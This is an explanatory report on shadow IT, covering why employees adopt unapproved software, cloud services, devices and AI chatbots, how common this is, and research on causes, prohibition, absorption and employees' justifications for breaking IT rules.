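# Shadow IT in organizations: why employees use unapproved tools, and what follows from banning or absorbing them

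## What shadow IT is and how common it is

Shadow IT is the hardware, software and online services that people use for work without the approval, and often without the knowledge, of their organization's IT department. *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT* (Kopper, Fürstenau and colleagues, 2018) describes a fairly ordinary case from the marketing group of a fast-growing German electronics company. At every trade fair, the group had to schedule meetings between sales staff and customers, track them and record the results, but no company system did this. The marketers knew from experience that the IT department was short of resources, so they subscribed to an online event-management service themselves. They used spreadsheets to move customer data from the service into the company's customer database. About ten people used the service. Some IT managers eventually noticed it while working on other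 projects for marketing, but marketing's own management and the compliance department did not know it existed.

Nobody meant any harm, and the service did what the group needed, but it also held client data that nobody responsible for data protection had thought about.

### Definition and types

Haag and Eckhardt (2017), in *Shadow IT*, define the term as any hardware, software or service that employees have built, brought in or used for their work "without explicit approval" from the organization, or even without its knowledge. Because approval must be explicit, a tool that the IT department has heard of but never ruled on is still shadow IT. The definition also covers tools that employees build themselves, which make up a good deal of shadow IT.

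Unapproved tools come in four types. Unapproved cloud services run on another company's servers and need only a browser and an account. For example, an employee might put a file on Dropbox or Google Drive because applying for the official remote connection would take too long. Self-made solutions are tools employees build with software already on their work computers, such as an Excel macro that automates a repetitive task. Self-installed applications are programs employees download onto company machines, such as a messaging program the rest of the team already uses. Self-acquired devices are private phones, laptops and USB sticks. The types overlap, since a private phone usually has unapproved cloud services on it.

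Devices are easy to overlook because people hardly think of them as IT. *Investigating the Security & Privacy Risks from Unsanctioned Technology Use by Educators* (2025) covers 432 teachers and university staff in the United States, of whom 87% used personal devices for teaching tasks. 277 of them had downloaded institutional documents, such as grade books or student data, onto those devices. Some of their schools may well permit personal devices, so the 87% is best read as an upper limit on the share who used unapproved ones.

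### When a tool stops being shadow IT

Kopper and colleagues classify an organization's systems by whether they are overt or covert and by who runs them. A system is overt if the people who ought to know about it do know about it, monitor it and apply the organization's controls to it. Otherwise it is covert. Running a system means buying, adapting and maintaining it, which either the IT department or a business unit (any user, team or department outside IT) can do. Covert systems are shadow IT. Overt systems are ordinary corporate IT if the IT department runs them, and business-managed IT if a business unit runs them in agreement with the IT department or shares the work with it.

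Business-managed IT can be open from the start. At a large German retailer in the same study, the e-commerce department started building its own web shop in 2011, commissioned by the board with a budget in the tens of millions of euros. The central IT department had no part in running the shop, but everyone knew about it, and it came to process more than 90% of the company's orders.

Many systems do begin covertly, though, and these can later change category. If the IT department finds an unapproved tool, reviews it and lets the business unit keep running it, the tool becomes business-managed IT. Its software, users and data are the same, but it is no longer shadow IT because it is no longer secret or unapproved. The change has practical effects, since the IT department can list a system, check its security and settle who maintains which part only if it knows the system exists.

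Shadow IT does not become fully overt as soon as the IT department learns of it. In the electronics company, an IT project manager knew that the marketers had bought an online tool but had no detailed picture of it and had not begun to monitor it. Kopper and colleagues therefore place the case partway between covert and overt, and they describe a range of such states. In another example from their study, engineers at an engineering company had built an order-management system in the early 2000s, which grew to several hundred users. The IT department's infrastructure team supplied servers for it, but an IT manager admitted not really knowing which processes it supported.

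Researchers disagree about what to call tools that employees use openly but without approval. Haag and Eckhardt call them overt shadow IT, and note that IT managers may ignore such a tool when the drawbacks of forcing everyone onto the official one would outweigh the benefits. Kopper and colleagues think the term is contradictory. The simplest solution is to define shadow IT by lack of approval, so that an openly used tool remains shadow IT until the IT department approves it.

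### Workarounds and malicious insiders

A workaround is any way of getting past an official system or rule that stands between an employee and a task. It need not involve unapproved IT. Haag and Eckhardt give the examples of an employee who collects data on paper and one who converts and edits PDF documents in Microsoft Word, which the company bought for other purposes. *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019), a review of 107 studies, likewise classes workarounds as the misuse of official IT. Such misuse can be hard to distinguish from shadow IT. Haag and Eckhardt count an unapproved Excel macro as shadow IT because it changes approved software rather than just using it in an unexpected way. Shadow IT is not always a workaround either, since some employees use WhatsApp for team communication only because their colleagues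 press them to.

Malicious insiders differ from the marketers in intent. An employee who sends the customer list to a competitor from a company email account has stolen data without using shadow IT. Haag and Eckhardt believe that most users of shadow IT mean well by their employer, but they note the exception of a whistleblower who carries evidence of wrongdoing out of the building on an unapproved USB stick. This may help society and harm the organization at the same time. Because the definition of shadow IT does not depend on motive, the two categories can overlap. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A good official event-management system would have removed the marketers' reason for buying their own, but it would not stop a data thief.

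An organization that finds or suspects unapproved tools has three broad responses. Prohibition means forbidding them through rules, technical blocks, penalties or a mix of these. Toleration means leaving them in use without forbidding or approving them. Absorption means bringing the tool, or the need behind it, into the approved system. The IT department can take the tool over, let the business unit run it openly, or supply an approved substitute. The electronics company was moving from toleration towards absorption. It wanted controls on the event service but meant to let marketing keep running it.

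### From spreadsheets to chatbots

Shadow IT is about as old as the office personal computer. Once a department had a spreadsheet program, it could build a tool in an afternoon instead of requesting one from a central computing department and waiting. These early systems took some skill to make and mostly stayed inside the building. Cloud services and smartphones removed both limits. An employee with an email address could now open an account in minutes, often for free, and the data went to a supplier the employer might never have heard of. Some organizations responded with bring-your-own-device policies, which allow employees to use their own phones and laptops for work, so those devices no longer count as shadow IT.

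The current phase of shadow IT began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and is called shadow AI, the use of unapproved AI tools. Typically, an employee uses a public chatbot through a private account. This takes even less effort than file storage, and the employee usually has to share some work material to get a useful answer. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) distinguish chatbots from a newer wave of agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. Many agents run on the employee's own computer with the employee's access rights. Canale and Soulis argue that agents will speed up the growth of shadow IT because an unapproved agent can write more unapproved scripts and automations.

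### How many people use unapproved tools

The figures from before chatbots are poor. Haag and Eckhardt repeat a claim from a 2016 trade article that 80% of end users and 90% of functional managers used shadow IT, and a 2015 claim that its true extent was ten times what chief information officers suspected. Klotz and colleagues also give the 80% figure but credit it to different work. None of these figures comes with the wording of the question asked.

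More recent summaries can be worse. *Shadow IT Transformation in the Post-Pandemic Digital Workplace* (Nugraha, Munir and Dirgantari, 2025), a review of 67 studies, reports that adoption rose from 30–40% before the pandemic to 41% in 2022 and is projected to reach 75% by 2027. But the 30–40% is a share of large companies' IT spending, while the 41% and 75% are shares of employees, so comparing the pre-pandemic figure with the later ones doesn't show a rise. Canale and Soulis trace the employee figures to a prediction by the research firm Gartner about people who "acquire, modify or create technology outside IT's visibility". The review's pooled adoption rate of 42.3% also deserves little weight, because the review gives 1,847 as both the number of duplicate records in its search results and the number of unique articles.

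The evidence is better for AI tools. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The University of Melbourne, where they work, and the consulting firm KPMG paid for the study. Of the 32,352 respondents who had jobs, 58% reported intentionally using AI tools at work at least once every few months, which the study classes as regular use. Only 31% reported using them weekly or daily.

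The employees who used AI then reported how they got access to it, and could choose more than one answer. Seventy percent used free public tools, 42% used tools from their employer, and 18% used public tools that they paid for. The survey did not cover whether employers had approved the free tools, so the 70% is not the rate of shadow AI.

A closer measure is that 44% of employees who used AI said they had done so in ways that contravened their organization's policies or guidelines, including 13% who answered "rarely". This figure leaves out the 27% of employees who never use AI at work. If everyone who uses AI was asked the question, the share among all employees is roughly a third. This still measures something slightly different from shadow AI, because an employee can break a policy by pasting customer records into the approved chatbot, or use a private account without breaking any policy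 if the company has none.

A much higher figure circulates in Britain. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports an October 2025 survey of 2,003 UK employees by the polling firm Censuswide. It found that 71% had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work at some point, and 51% did so every week. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited the 71% figure in a blog post, *The hidden risks of shadow AI*, on September 7, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*. The citation lends the figure some authority, but both sources rely on the same survey.

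Microsoft sells AI assistants to employers, and its announcement quotes the head of its UK business saying that only "enterprise-grade AI" gives organizations the security they need. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it fits poorly with the Melbourne results. Gillespie and colleagues found that between 58% and 66% of employees in the UK, the United States, Canada and Australia used AI at work in late 2024, counting approved tools and occasional use. If both surveys are right, the share of employees using unapproved AI grew in less than a year to exceed the share who had been using any AI at work. This is possible because adoption was growing quickly, but it is at least as likely that the two samples differed.

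The same doubt applies to a survey that the security firm BlackFog commissioned from Sapio Research in November 2025. *Risks of 'Shadow AI'* (Rowe) reports that 86% of its 2,000 respondents in the UK and the United States used AI tools for work at least weekly. In the Melbourne study, a year earlier, the share in advanced economies was about 24%. Growth is unlikely to account for all of that gap. Estimates also depend heavily on how unapproved use is defined. In the BlackFog survey, about 34% of respondents used the free version of a tool that their company had approved, according to *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* (Milburn, 2026). An IT department that bought the paid version for its data protection would call this unapproved use, but many of the employees would not.

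Censuswide also polled 500 UK managers, directors and executives for the design studio Studio Graphene, and 48% knew or suspected that employees in their organization used unapproved AI tools, according to Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026). A manager could answer yes because of a single employee, so the 48% can't be compared with a share of employees. At the low end, *Shadow AI in government* (Butler, 2026), an article for the information company Thomson Reuters, reports that 27% of government professionals used AI tools their organization had not sanctioned. One reason may be that they use less AI, as government was among the sectors with the lowest use in the Melbourne study.

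Headlines sometimes change the definition a survey used. In Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, 45% of employees regularly used AI on work devices, up from 15% the year before. The headline of Nasstar's *Shadow AI triples in a year*, a vendor's blog post, gives the same 45% as the share who use unapproved tools. A 2024 survey of 31,000 people by Microsoft and LinkedIn could be misread in a similar way. Canale and Soulis cite its finding that 78% of AI users bring their own AI tools to work, but many of them may have permission to do so.

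Nearly all these numbers depend on what people are willing to admit. The Melbourne survey was anonymous, but Gillespie and colleagues still suspect that it understates improper use, since respondents like to look respectable. In the same survey, 57% of AI users said they had hidden their use of AI at work or presented its output as their own. Vendors' surveys probably overstate unapproved use, because a company that sells the remedy gains from a large number, and asking whether someone has ever used an unapproved tool tends to produce one. Scanning computers does not depend on honest answers. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's count across nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had installed at least one connector that links AI agents to other software. But developers are not typical employees, and finding a program on a computer does not show whether anyone approved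 it.

Even honest employees cannot accurately report their use of unapproved tools if they do not know the rules. *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025), a study of schools and universities, summarizes earlier corporate research that found limited awareness of company policy. In the Melbourne survey, almost one employee in five did not know whether their organization had a policy on generative AI, and 56% of AI users had used it at work without knowing whether their employer allowed it. When asked about unapproved tools, these employees can only guess, so some will report tools their employer allows and others will leave out tools it does not.

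## How unmet needs and slow approval lead to unapproved tools

The marketers who bought their own event-management service had a task that no company system supported, and they did not expect the IT department to find time for it. Researchers have found the same combination at insurers, engineering firms, hospitals and public utilities. Employees differ in how readily they break rules, but the organization creates both the need for a tool and the difficulty of getting one approved.

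Klotz and colleagues sort the causes they found in 107 studies into enablers, motivators and missing barriers. Enablers are conditions that let a business unit get a tool without help, such as cheap online services. Motivators are the unit's reasons for wanting a tool. A barrier is missing when no rule prevents the unit from getting the tool, or when employees do not know the rule. The table gives the share of studies that mention each cause.

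| Group | Cause | Share of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Enabler | Technology that is easy to get and use | 21% |
| Enabler | Employees with IT skills | 17% |
| Motivator | Poor alignment between the IT department and business units | 41% |
| Motivator | Shortcomings of official systems | 41% |
| Motivator | Employees' drive to perform, and the example of their peers | 30% |
| Motivator | Slow IT department | 21% |
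| Motivator | Expected savings | 19% |
| Motivator | Uncertain business environment | 10% |
| Motivator | Too few skills or resources in the IT department | 7% |
| Motivator | Business unit's loss of power | 4% |
| Missing barrier | No restrictions | 12% |
| Missing barrier | Employees unaware of rules or consequences | 8% |

Poor alignment means that the IT department's plans and services do not fit the work of the business units. IT staff may know little about the business, or may demand extensive documentation even for a small pilot project. After enough bad experiences, the business units stop trusting them. Shortcomings of official systems include rigidity, complexity and wrong data. Researchers often mention enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, software packages that handle a company's finances, purchasing, stock and staff records together. The two categories overlap a good deal;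 for example, a sales system that does not suit the sales staff could count under either.

Missing barriers alone cannot cause shadow IT, because employees must also want a tool. But missing barriers are common. Klotz and colleagues cite a study of nine organizations, four of which had no policy that covered shadow IT. Some organizations leave the barrier out on purpose. *Justifications for the Implementation of Shadow IT Solutions by Functional Departments* (Magunduni, 2019) describes a petroleum company where departments could introduce their own software as long as they told the IT department.

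The percentages show how many studies mention each cause, not how much shadow IT the cause produces. A study counts whether it investigated the cause or repeated it from earlier work, and 22 of the 107 studies collected no data. The percentages also cover business-managed IT, not just shadow IT. Motivators came up in 77% of the studies published up to 2015 but in only 62% of later ones. Klotz and colleagues think this happened because researchers understood the causes better by then and had turned to the question of management. The drop does not mean that business units had fewer reasons to get their own tools.

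### How a request fails

An official request for a tool can fail even if no one refuses it. For *Central IT or Shadow IT?*, Chua, Storey and Chen (2014) interviewed 19 people, mostly in pairs of a chief information officer (the executive in charge of IT) and a senior user from the same organization. Several of the officers explained frankly why they could not help everyone.

Shadow IT starts with a real but small need. At one manufacturer of medical products, laboratory staff kept using expired reagents because they did not read the labels. A simple list that highlighted expired stock would solve the problem, and no other department would need it.

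If a team takes such a need to the IT department, the request joins a queue. One chief information officer described a top-ten list of projects that a group in the organization reviewed every month. The IT department might have five under way and be starting the sixth when a more valuable request came in. It would then set the sixth aside for the new request. At the next meeting, the unfinished projects had to compete with more new ones for a place on the list. This process took up all the department's spare capacity.

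In almost all the organizations that Chua and colleagues studied, IT projects competed for approval, money and staff, and important ones failed for lack of capacity. A small request can lose out every month to larger projects that serve several departments. When an employee asked for more e-learning, one chief information officer agreed completely but saw a "fat chance" of the idea reaching the priority list. Purchasing rules can make approval harder still. A public hospital may have to collect three quotes and check a product against quality criteria, which makes it virtually impossible to buy from a start-up.

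The New Zealand government guide *Why people use shadow cloud* (Digital.govt.nz) points out that a business unit can often get a cloud service with just a credit card or a free trial. The unit can start work the same day, while its request is still waiting for a place on the list.

Business units often don't make a request at all. If the last one went badly, they may not bother with another. Whether they ask depends on how much trouble they expect, which is the starting point of the most developed explanation of shadow IT.

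### The transaction cost explanation

*On the Emergence of Shadow IT* (Zimmermann and Rentrop, 2014) treats the choice as a make-or-buy decision. It borrows the concept of transaction costs from economics. These are the costs of arranging and supervising an exchange, on top of the cost of producing the good or service. Ronald Coase used the concept in 1937 to explain why firms exist when people could trade with each other on a market.

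These costs arise inside a company too. A business unit that wants an official tool has to find out what the IT department offers, specify what it needs, negotiate over scope and budget, and wait. After delivery, it has to check the result and ask for changes. A unit that provides its own tool avoids these steps but bears the cost of producing it.

Zimmermann and Rentrop turn this into a decision rule. The business unit compares two options: the savings it expects from its own tool minus the initial cost of producing it, and the savings it expects from an official tool minus the transaction cost of dealing with the IT department. It chooses whichever is larger. If both are negative, it does nothing and the need stays unmet. In most of the cases they studied, people expected the same savings either way, so the business unit chooses shadow IT whenever it expects dealing with the IT department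 to cost more than producing its own tool.

Suppose a tool would save a team 20 days of work. The team expects to spend 12 days on specifications, meetings and reminders if it asks the IT department for the tool, or 3 days if it builds a spreadsheet itself. The spreadsheet would save 17 days overall and the IT department's tool 8, so the team builds the spreadsheet. If building its own tool would take 40 days, the team would go to the IT department instead. If building took 40 days and going through IT took 30, the team would carry on without a tool.

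The rule helps organize the causes that Klotz and colleagues list. Shortcomings of official systems create the need. Poor alignment and a slow IT department raise B, while employees' IT skills and cheap online services lower C. Shadow IT can therefore grow even if the IT department gets no slower. A free chatbot reduces C to almost nothing, so even a fairly quick approval process may not seem worth the wait.

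To test the idea, Zimmermann and Rentrop first interviewed 17 practitioners from large French, German and Swiss companies, who described 39 examples of shadow IT. In 34 of the 39, the IT department and the business unit were poorly aligned, and the business unit had expected the official route to be cumbersome. Power considerations were decisive in 11 examples, and personal habits or attachment to a technology in 9.

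They then spent three to four months in each of three companies, listing every IT tool that supported certain processes. They told the staff that they were surveying the IT architecture, because people might not have admitted to breaking a policy. At an insurer where the IT department and the business units worked well together, 6 tools, or 15% of the total, were shadow IT. At an engineering company with a long-standing distance between the two sides, 52 tools, or 57%, were shadow IT. In the marketing department of a fast-growing electronics company, where the two sides were also poorly aligned, 41 tools, or 66%, were shadow IT.

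The pattern fits the theory, but there were only three companies, and they differed in size, industry and growth as well as in alignment. Each tool also counts equally in the percentages, whether it is a small spreadsheet or a company-wide system, so 66% of the tools may account for much more or less than 66% of the work.

Poor alignment alone would not explain some other details from the three companies. The insurer still had some shadow IT, mostly small improvised tools for organizing work or for rare requirements. This makes sense if every exchange with an IT department takes some effort, however good the relationship. When a tool looked too complex to build or buy alone, business units at the two poorly aligned companies went to the IT department after all, and some at the engineering company went without. Many of the unapproved tools had begun as quick experiments by people who "just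 wanted to try an idea", and C is lowest for such experiments.

The main weakness is that nobody measured the costs. Zimmermann and Rentrop acknowledge that they used only qualitative data and that such costs are hard to determine. Because the theory concerns the costs that people *expect*, almost any case can fit it afterwards. If a business unit went around the IT department, it must have expected the official route to cost more. The theory also assumes that a business unit has no transaction costs for its own tool. This is plausible for a homemade spreadsheet, but a team that subscribes to a cloud service has transaction costs because it must choose a supplier and accept its terms.

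The decision rule also leaves out maintenance and risks to other departments. C covers only the initial effort, but some of the small prototypes at the engineering company grew into large systems that somebody had to maintain. Zimmermann and Rentrop therefore describe shadow IT as reasonable from the business unit's point of view, but less reasonable for the organization as a whole.

An easy request process does not always prevent shadow IT. For *Who is the IT Department Anyway*, van Acken, Jansen and colleagues (2024) surveyed 450 employees of a Dutch professional services firm. Employees could install extra software after giving a justification in a prompt, yet all types of unapproved tools turned up across departments and ranks. There may well have been more with a stricter process, and a prompt for installing programs does not cover cloud services. Some needs also come from outside the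 company, as when a client wants to exchange files through a storage service the firm does not use.

### When going outside the IT department seems legitimate

Some business units have needs and the means to meet them but still do not buy or build their own tools, so cost cannot be the only consideration. Chua and colleagues explain this with legitimacy, a term from organization theory for the shared sense that something is proper and acceptable. In their account, what happens depends on whether the organization as a whole and the IT department each see the tool as legitimate, and on whether the business unit can buy or build it.

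The manufacturer of medical products needed a government licence, which came with strict requirements for its computer systems. Employees did not build their own tools for anything critical to patient safety because they understood how badly the organization would suffer if an outside body discovered one. The IT department's own rules mattered less. But employees saw nothing wrong with shadow IT in less central parts of the business, and the laboratory solved its problem with a spreadsheet that marked expired reagents in red. One employee reasoned that if the spreadsheet failed, the laboratory would be no worse off than it had been without it.

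When neither the organization nor the IT department would accept a tool, a business unit that can get it anyway tends to keep it hidden. Whether the unit can get it depends on ordinary things such as installed software and budgets. One chief information officer explained that employees could build databases in Microsoft Access because it was already on their computers, but could not get professional development tools. Another described departments that reclassified spending to hire a developer, sometimes for $50,000 to $70,000.

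A business unit that cannot get a tool may adapt one it already has. One team needed software to organize its workflow, but its request was too low a priority and its two data analysts could not write even simple macros. The team instead used its automatic telephone dialling system to sort and assign the work. Chua and colleagues include this in their account of shadow IT, but by the usual definition it is a workaround rather than shadow IT, because the dialling system was official and nobody had changed its code.

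Sometimes a request fails even though the IT department wants to help. The chief information officer who saw no chance for the e-learning request gave the employee 20,000 dollars to start with an open-source product. Another offered to bring in outside contractors if the business unit could pay for them. In such cases the obstacle is the organization's system for ranking and funding projects, and the IT department helps people get around it. A tool the IT department has paid for is arguably closer to business-managed IT than to shadow IT.

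The legitimacy theory is less convincing than its examples. Chua and colleagues say it can predict what form shadow IT will take, but they often infer legitimacy from the outcome, which is close to circular. They conclude that an IT department saw a tool as legitimate because it agreed to maintain it, and that the organization did not because otherwise the tool would have gone through official channels. Two of their seven patterns also begin with the same conditions: the organization accepts the tool, the IT department does not, and the business unit can get it. In one, the IT department later replaces the tool with its own system; in the other, the tool displaces the official system. Knowing the three factors is not enough to predict which will happen.

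The sample was also small, and the study began as a commission from an IT service provider that wanted to know whether IT departments would buy products that detect shadow IT. The provider supplied the list of customers to interview. For these reasons, the organizations may not be typical, though the provider had little to gain from the officers' accounts of their own queues.

### Regaining control

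A business unit may also build its own tool to regain control it lost to a company-wide system. Kerr, Houghton and Burgess (2007), in *Power Relationships that Lead to the Development of Feral Systems*, studied an Australian transport utility with over 13,000 employees that was introducing an ERP system, SAP R/3, for 6,000 users. ("Feral system" is their name for an unapproved system that employees build themselves.) The utility's operational managers preferred an older package from a local software firm and believed that the organization had chosen SAP to suit its financial managers. Many employees kept their own spreadsheets and databases, and Kerr and colleagues conclude that they did so "to gain back some control" over their work.

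The interviews support this conclusion only weakly. One analyst tracked deliveries in a spreadsheet because goods appeared in SAP's inventory only after the receiving station had acknowledged them. The analyst needed the information earlier, to plan and to tell customers what was happening. That unmet need explains the spreadsheet without any struggle for control. The timing also raises doubt. Of the 47 interviews, 31 took place before SAP R/3 went live, and some employees were already describing their own databases then. Those databases cannot have been a reaction to the new system, although they may have been one to an earlier version of SAP.

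Kerr and colleagues concede that some of the tools may have been older, but they think power is the more likely explanation because nearly all the operational managers had found the old package a very good fit for their work. That fit is at least as good a reason to think instead that the managers missed the old package's functions and rebuilt them.

Power can also determine how openly people use an unapproved tool. Spierings, Kerr and Houghton (2012), in *What Drives the End User to Build a Feral Information System?*, report a pilot study with ten interviews at a smaller Australian utility. They consider what employees do when an official system fits local work badly and slows them down, but managers expect the same output as before. Employees with neither influence nor IT skills have to use the system anyway. Influential employees without the skills can refuse to use it, as salespeople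 at another company did when they argued that it was costing the firm income. Skilled employees without influence build their own tools and hide them, while employees with both skills and influence run theirs openly.

An unapproved tool can begin as a way to save time and later depend on powerful managers for protection. At the utility, an employee who was tired of copying data between systems wrote a web application that drew it directly from the company's databases. The IT department did not know about it at first. The application became popular with a few hundred colleagues, and its author came to rely on managers who had enough power to ignore the IT department.

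Unapproved tools may in turn shift power between business units and the IT department. *Shadow systems, risk, and shifting power relations in organizations* (Furstenau, Rothe and Sandner, 2017) uses a case study of a savings bank to derive two feedback cycles in which these shifts help keep such systems in use.

It is hard to tell how common the power motive is. Only 4% of the studies in the review by Klotz and colleagues mention a business unit's loss of power, but Zimmermann and Rentrop found power to be decisive in 11 of their 39 examples (28%). Their category was somewhat broader because it included departments that simply valued their independence. Even so, the difference suggests that a cause can be fairly common and still attract little research.

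### How good the evidence is

Of the 107 studies that Klotz and colleagues reviewed, 63 were purely qualitative, and most of those relied on interviews and case studies. Only 16 were purely quantitative, and 6 mixed the two approaches. Five of the 107 used experiments.

Interviews are a good way to learn how a request gets stuck, which a questionnaire would probably miss, but they are much worse at showing how often this happens or how much it matters. In many of the studies, researchers also start from existing unapproved tools and trace where they came from. This way they will hear about slow IT departments, but will not learn how many business units faced the same delays and waited. The three company studies by Zimmermann and Rentrop are more informative than their expert interviews because the company studies also recorded official tools and unmet needs.

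People who have broken a rule may also blame a slow IT department as an excuse. This is less of a concern with Zimmermann and Rentrop's interviews, because 10 of their 17 experts worked in IT and had no obvious motive to criticize their own departments. However, those ten were describing other people's decisions.

Surveys reach more people, but they have not settled the question. *Understanding Shadow IT usage*, a study of 345 employees in Nigeria, uses a statistical model to relate access to IT, work overload and strain to shadow IT, and recommends better systems and lighter workloads to reduce it. A survey can show that overloaded employees use more unapproved tools, but it cannot easily show that overload is the reason. Some results also point the other way. Klotz and colleagues cite a study in which users and non-users of an unapproved system found the official one equally useful.

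The best test of whether slow approval causes shadow IT would be to speed up approval in some business units and compare them with others. Neither Zimmermann and Rentrop nor Chua and colleagues did this or measured how long requests had waited. Their work makes it very plausible that delay pushes people towards unapproved tools, but they did not estimate how many of those tools faster approval would have prevented.

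## How employees weigh and justify breaking the rule

Two employees in the same department face the same slow approval process, yet one waits for the official tool and the other opens an account with an online service the same afternoon. The transaction cost explanation compares the trouble of dealing with the IT department with the trouble of getting a tool without it. For an individual employee, two more considerations come in: someone may find out, and breaking a rule can feel wrong. An employee will use the unapproved tool if

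gain in work − effort − (probability of detection × penalty) − discomfort of breaking a rule

comes to more than the value of waiting for the official route. Nobody does this sum at their desk, and discomfort has no natural unit. But the comparison helps to show which changes would alter a decision and which would not.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and measures gains and losses in hours of the employee's own working time. An analyst is starting a ten-week project with many recorded interviews. An online transcription service that her employer has not approved would take 2 hours to set up and save her 2 hours a week, or 20 in all. She puts the chance of detection at 10% and would give up 40 hours to avoid the formal warning that would follow, so the expected penalty is 4 hours. She would give up another 5 hours to avoid the discomfort of breaking the rule. The service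 is therefore worth 20 − 2 − 4 − 5 = 9 hours to her.

An employee needs an hour to write a request for an official tool, and approval takes eight weeks. That leaves two weeks in which the tool would save her four hours, or three after subtracting the hour spent on the request, so she opens an account with the unapproved tool instead.

| Situation | Unapproved tool | Waiting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
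| Starting point | 9 | 3 | Unapproved tool |
| Approval takes 2 weeks | 9 | 15 | Wait |
| Chance of detection is 20% | 5 | 3 | Unapproved tool |
| Chance of detection is 30% | 1 | 3 | Wait |
| 30% detection, and a justification removes the discomfort | 6 | 3 | Unapproved tool |
| 2-week approval, and a justification removes the discomfort | 14 | 15 | Wait |

The employee initially prefers the unapproved service. Her choice changes if approval takes less than five weeks or if the chance of detection rises above 25%. Doubling the initial chance of detection is not enough. A good justification does not change her initial preference, but it cancels the effect of a 30% chance of detection. It does not quite cancel the effect of two-week approval, although it would with slightly different numbers.

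The example assumes that the IT department approves the request. If it refuses half of all requests, and the analyst goes without a tool after a refusal, then even two-week approval is worth only 7 hours on average, and she would again choose the unapproved service. Fear of refusal came up at the Dutch professional services firm that van Acken and colleagues studied. Employees there could submit a program to an online service desk, which would approve it after checking things like the licence and the supplier, but they seem to have rarely done so. One manager did not know who the IT department was and described approaching it as "a negotiation you need to win", because a refusal would leave the team unable to do the client's project.

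### Deterrence

The penalty term comes from deterrence theory, which criminologists use to explain why people obey the law. The theory assumes that people are self-interested and refrain from an offence if they expect the punishment to outweigh the gain, which depends on how likely, severe and swift they think the punishment will be. Researchers who study workplace security have mostly ignored swiftness and multiplied likelihood by severity. Severity then matters little if hardly anyone expects to get caught. If the analyst put the chance of detection at 1%, a 400-hour penalty would deter her no more than the 40-hour one does now.

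Vance, Siponen and Straub (2020), in *Effects of Sanctions, Moral Beliefs, and Neutralization on Information Security Policy Violations*, tested the theory on 615 employees of a multinational company in 48 countries. Each employee read one of six short stories about someone who broke the company's security policy, for example by sharing a password or using unencrypted portable storage, and then rated how likely they were to do the same. Neither formal penalties nor the disapproval of people who mattered to them was statistically significantly related to their answers. Nguyen (2023), in *Understanding Shadow IT usage intention*, surveyed people online, recruiting mainly through LinkedIn, and similarly found that expected sanctions did not predict whether they intended to use shadow IT.

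These results are weaker evidence against penalties than they may seem. Everyone in the study by Vance and colleagues worked for the same company, so differences in the punishment they expected probably came mostly from how they perceived similar rules. The study therefore does not show what would happen if the company tripled its checks. Both studies also measured intentions, and people may not do what they intend.

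### Neutralization

Employees can do little about the penalty for using an unapproved tool, but they can do much to ease their discomfort about breaking the rule. One way is neutralization, which means justifying a violation so that one can commit it without feeling like a rule-breaker. The sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza proposed the idea in 1957 to explain juvenile delinquency. In their account, young offenders mostly accept society's rules but have reasons for thinking the rules do not apply this time.

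Sykes and Matza described five such reasons: the offender had no choice, nobody got hurt, the victim deserved it, the people who made the rules are no better, or loyalty to friends came first. Later researchers added more. In *Justifying Shadow IT Usage*, Haag and Eckhardt (2015) chose three that they thought would suit unapproved tools especially well. Employees can plead necessity, because the deadline is tomorrow and the IT department will not have repaired the official system by then. They can say that the tool only speeds up their work and harms nobody. Or they can blame the IT managers for making unreasonable rules. Haag and Eckhardt planned a laboratory experiment to test these ideas, but their paper contains no results.

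In a later study, a justification outside their three did predict use. Silic, Barlow and Back (2017), in *A new perspective on neutralization and deterrence*, surveyed employees of four organizations and found that both the intention to use shadow IT and its actual use were related to the "metaphor of the ledger", the idea that past good conduct earns credit that can offset a violation. An employee who has worked three weekends in a row and never missed a security course might feel entitled to one unapproved file-sharing account. According to Haag and Eckhardt, earlier research found the same excuse among employees who used the company's internet connection for private browsing.

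Employees who plead necessity rely on the IT department being slow, so they lose that excuse if approval takes two days. The ledger excuse, that a good record offsets a violation, remains available however quickly IT approves tools. It is most available to people with good records, which suggests that an organization should not assume its most conscientious staff avoid unapproved tools.

People seem to excuse different IT violations in different ways, so the ledger is not a general excuse for breaking the rules. Haag and Eckhardt cite a 2013 study of password sharing by Barlow and colleagues, in which necessity mattered most and the ledger had no significant effect. In the same study, management's arguments against the excuses worked about as well as reminders of the penalties.

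An excuse can only cause a violation if it comes first. If people use the tool and then think of a reason, users will still report more excuses in surveys than other employees do. Sykes and Matza assumed that the justification came first, and Haag and Eckhardt cite a 2012 longitudinal study of adolescents that supports them. It also found that accepting such excuses once may make later violations easier. It is less clear whether the same order holds for office workers who use unapproved tools. The same employee could do both, talking herself into the first unapproved tool and then using her experience with it to excuse the next.

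### Shame and moral belief

Shame is the painful feeling of falling short of the person you want to be. Some criminologists treat it as a self-imposed punishment, which would make it part of deterrence. Others object that deterrence theory is about calculation, while shame is an emotion. In the analyst's comparison, shame counts as part of the discomfort of breaking a rule, because she can feel it even if nobody finds out.

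Silic and colleagues examined whether shame is a mediator, a step through which penalties and excuses affect behavior. In their account, an employee who expects punishment would feel more ashamed of using the tool, one with a good excuse would feel less ashamed, and that shame would then influence the decision. They found that both expected punishment (deterrence) and excuses (neutralization) were linked to shame. Because this was a survey, the data show only that the answers were correlated, and the causal order comes from the researchers' model. The influence could also run the other way, since an employee who feels little shame for some other reason may find excuses more convincing.

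Vance and colleagues measured how strongly several attitudes were related to the intention to break the policy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship. The coefficient was −0.12 for shame and 0.20 for acceptance of excuses. Moral belief, or how wrong the employee considered the act, had by far the strongest relationship, at −0.47. Part of this strength may come from the method, since someone who has said that an act is wrong will hesitate to say in the same questionnaire that they would do it.

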